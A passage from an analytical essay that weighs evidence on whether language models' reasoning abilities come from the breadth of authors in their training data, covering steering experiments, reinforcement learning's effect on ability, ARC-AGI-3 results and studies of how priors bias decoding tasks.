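To check the method, Kim and colleagues removed the speakers' names from transcripts of 1,196 human debates and had Gemini estimate the number of speakers in each. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.86 with the true numbers. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the check doesn't show that Gemini would count only one speaker in the notes of someone arguing with themselves.

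To test for cause and effect, the researchers steered a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, using a feature that responds to expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". On 1,024 arithmetic puzzles about combining given numbers to reach a target, adding the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Adding it also increased all four conversational behaviours and activated a wider range of features related to personality and expertise.

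The gain is large, but Kim and colleagues picked this feature out of 32,768. Steering with a random conversational feature improved accuracy by only about four points more than steering with a random feature of another kind. The surprise feature also made the model check its results about six more times per puzzle. So "Oh!" may help because a correction often follows it, whether or not a second speaker makes the correction.

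In another experiment, they trained a small base model, Qwen-2.5-3B, by reinforcement learning on similar puzzles. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and its output came to include more questions to itself and more disagreement with itself, although the reward depended only on the answer and its format. Before reinforcement learning, they also fine-tuned some copies of the model on dialogues between several characters and others on monologues that solved the same problems correctly. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the dialogue version was right about 38% of the time and the monologue version 28%. With Llama-3.2-3B, the scores after 150 steps were 40% and 18%.

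This comparison is stronger evidence than the steering because both versions trained on the same problems with correct answers. However, dialogues naturally contain more doubts and corrections than monologues, so a fairer comparison would use monologues in which one person questions and checks each step as often as the characters do.

Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind simulating a discussion. Either way, their examples contain only two to seven voices, which differ mostly in how they approach a problem. A model with a fairly narrow prior could produce these voices, so the results are much stronger evidence that using several perspectives helps than that distinguishing millions of authors does.

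### Does reinforcement learning add ability or select it?

Reinforcement learning is a more general challenge to the claim that breadth produces capability. Post-training usually narrows the range of authors a model writes as, yet scores in mathematics and programming rise, so a model evidently doesn't need to display a wide range to perform well. Breadth could still explain the performance if reinforcement learning mostly selects abilities that the base model learned from the many authors in its training data.

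Yue and colleagues argue for selection in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They report that the base models could already generate the reasoning that the trained models produced, and that the range of problems a model could solve often shrank as training went on. One can measure that range by giving a model many attempts at each problem and counting the problems it solves at least once. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, and training makes it solve 70% of problems every time and the rest never. The trained model does much better on a single attempt, but with enough attempts the base model would probably solve nearly all the problems, while the trained model would still solve only 70%.

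| Attempts at each problem | Solved at least once by the base model | Solved at least once after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 70% |
| 10 | 40% | 70% |
| 100 | 99% | 70% |

Training has made this model far more useful, although the base model could already solve every problem that the trained one can.

Counting a problem as solved after one success in many attempts can overstate the base model's ability. If the answer is a whole number from 1 to 100, random guessing will find it within 100 attempts 63% of the time. Evaluators therefore need to check the reasoning as well as the answer.

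The answer also depends on how unlikely a solution can be and still count as something the base model could do. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time. It would produce the whole solution about once in 29 billion attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model succeeds 36% of the time. The base model could already produce each step, but nobody would have said it could solve the problem.

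Reinforcement learning on such problems alone would fail, because the model would almost never receive a reward. Training could succeed if it started with two-step problems, which the base model solves 9% of the time, and gradually lengthened them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that training with a curriculum (a planned sequence of tasks) can take a model beyond what its base model can do. The two sides may therefore disagree more about whether to call a reliable combination of existing steps a new ability than about what training does.

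Yue and colleagues also found that training a model on a stronger model's solutions can introduce new patterns of reasoning. In the mixture-of-authors view, such training adds a new author to the data, whereas reinforcement learning starts from text the model can already write.

If reinforcement learning only selects among abilities the model already has, those abilities came from earlier training, as the capability claim requires. But they might not depend on learning from many authors, since a model could learn a skill like long multiplication from a single good teacher. If reinforcement learning adds abilities, part of what a finished model can do didn't come from imitating authors.

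### Puzzles that no author has described

ARC-AGI-3 is a useful test case because its interactive puzzles come with no instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the puzzles. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best model at the benchmark's release in March 2026 scored 0.50%. In September, the foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on its Standard harness, the software that connects any developer's model to the puzzles.

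The models that scored below 1% in March had presumably learned from text by an enormous range of authors, so a broad prior was not enough for this kind of task. Human text probably did not gain many new kinds of author in the next six months, so the rise more plausibly came from changes in training, model size or the use of long reasoning.

However, the two scores come from different models, so we can't tell which change mattered, or how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. Developers may also have trained their models on similar puzzles. Although nobody has described these puzzles, many people have written about working out the rules of unfamiliar games. A model could learn from this writing to test one action at a time and keep track of what it has ruled out. The high score therefore doesn't show that human authors contributed nothing.

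The foundation also tested GPT-6 Astra on a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing long contexts, and the model scored 99.9%. The 37-point difference between the two harnesses apparently depended on how well the system kept track of what had already happened, and didn't require a broader prior or a better persona.

### The prior and the mechanisms

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI alignment, objects that "the prior is not the gears". He uses "gears" to mean the internal features a network develops to model the situations described in its training text, which post-training can assemble into a capable agent. A network that has learned to predict the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen has the features it needs to play like him, even if nearly everyone else in the corpus plays worse.

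This is a good argument against judging a model's potential by its average author. It is weaker against the claim that a wide range of authors helps, because some author in the corpus must have the skill. A network of limited size may also fail to learn a skill that only one author in a million has. But in Nesov's account, authors matter because of the features a model needs to predict their text. The model's ability to tell authors apart could matter much less.

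*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a prior can interfere with a mechanism the network already has. When GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher, it was right 51% of the time if the answer was a likely sentence but only 13% if it was an unlikely one. When it reversed a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. Each task requires the same procedure whether the answer is likely or unlikely, so likelihood should make no difference.

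Bayes' rule suggests how this could happen. Suppose GPT-4's decoding of the letters favours the correct sentence over a more natural one by 100 to 1, but the natural sentence is 1,000 times as common in English. The overall odds are then 10 to 1 in favour of the natural sentence. More reliable decoding, with odds of 100,000 to 1, would make the correct sentence more likely. A broader prior over authors would probably help much less, since hardly any kind of author writes very unlikely sentences.

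How common a task is also affects how well a model does it. GPT-4 correctly translated 42% of sentences into the usual version of Pig Latin, a children's word game, but only 23% into a rare version. McCoy and colleagues found similar differences between common and rare tasks of equal complexity. This qualifies Nesov's objection, because frequency in the corpus seems to affect how well a network learns a procedure, as well as which answer it prefers.

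The five models McCoy and colleagues tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, came out before reasoning models were common, and most of the tests had the models answer directly. They note that prompting a model to work step by step can substantially raise its accuracy, and they claim only that unlikely answers are harder for language models, not impossible. If a model writes down each decoded letter before it writes the sentence, it has more evidence to counter its bias toward likely English. Researchers could test whether reinforcement learning strengthens this habit by giving the same ciphers to a base model and its reasoning version and comparing how much accuracy each loses on unlikely sentences.
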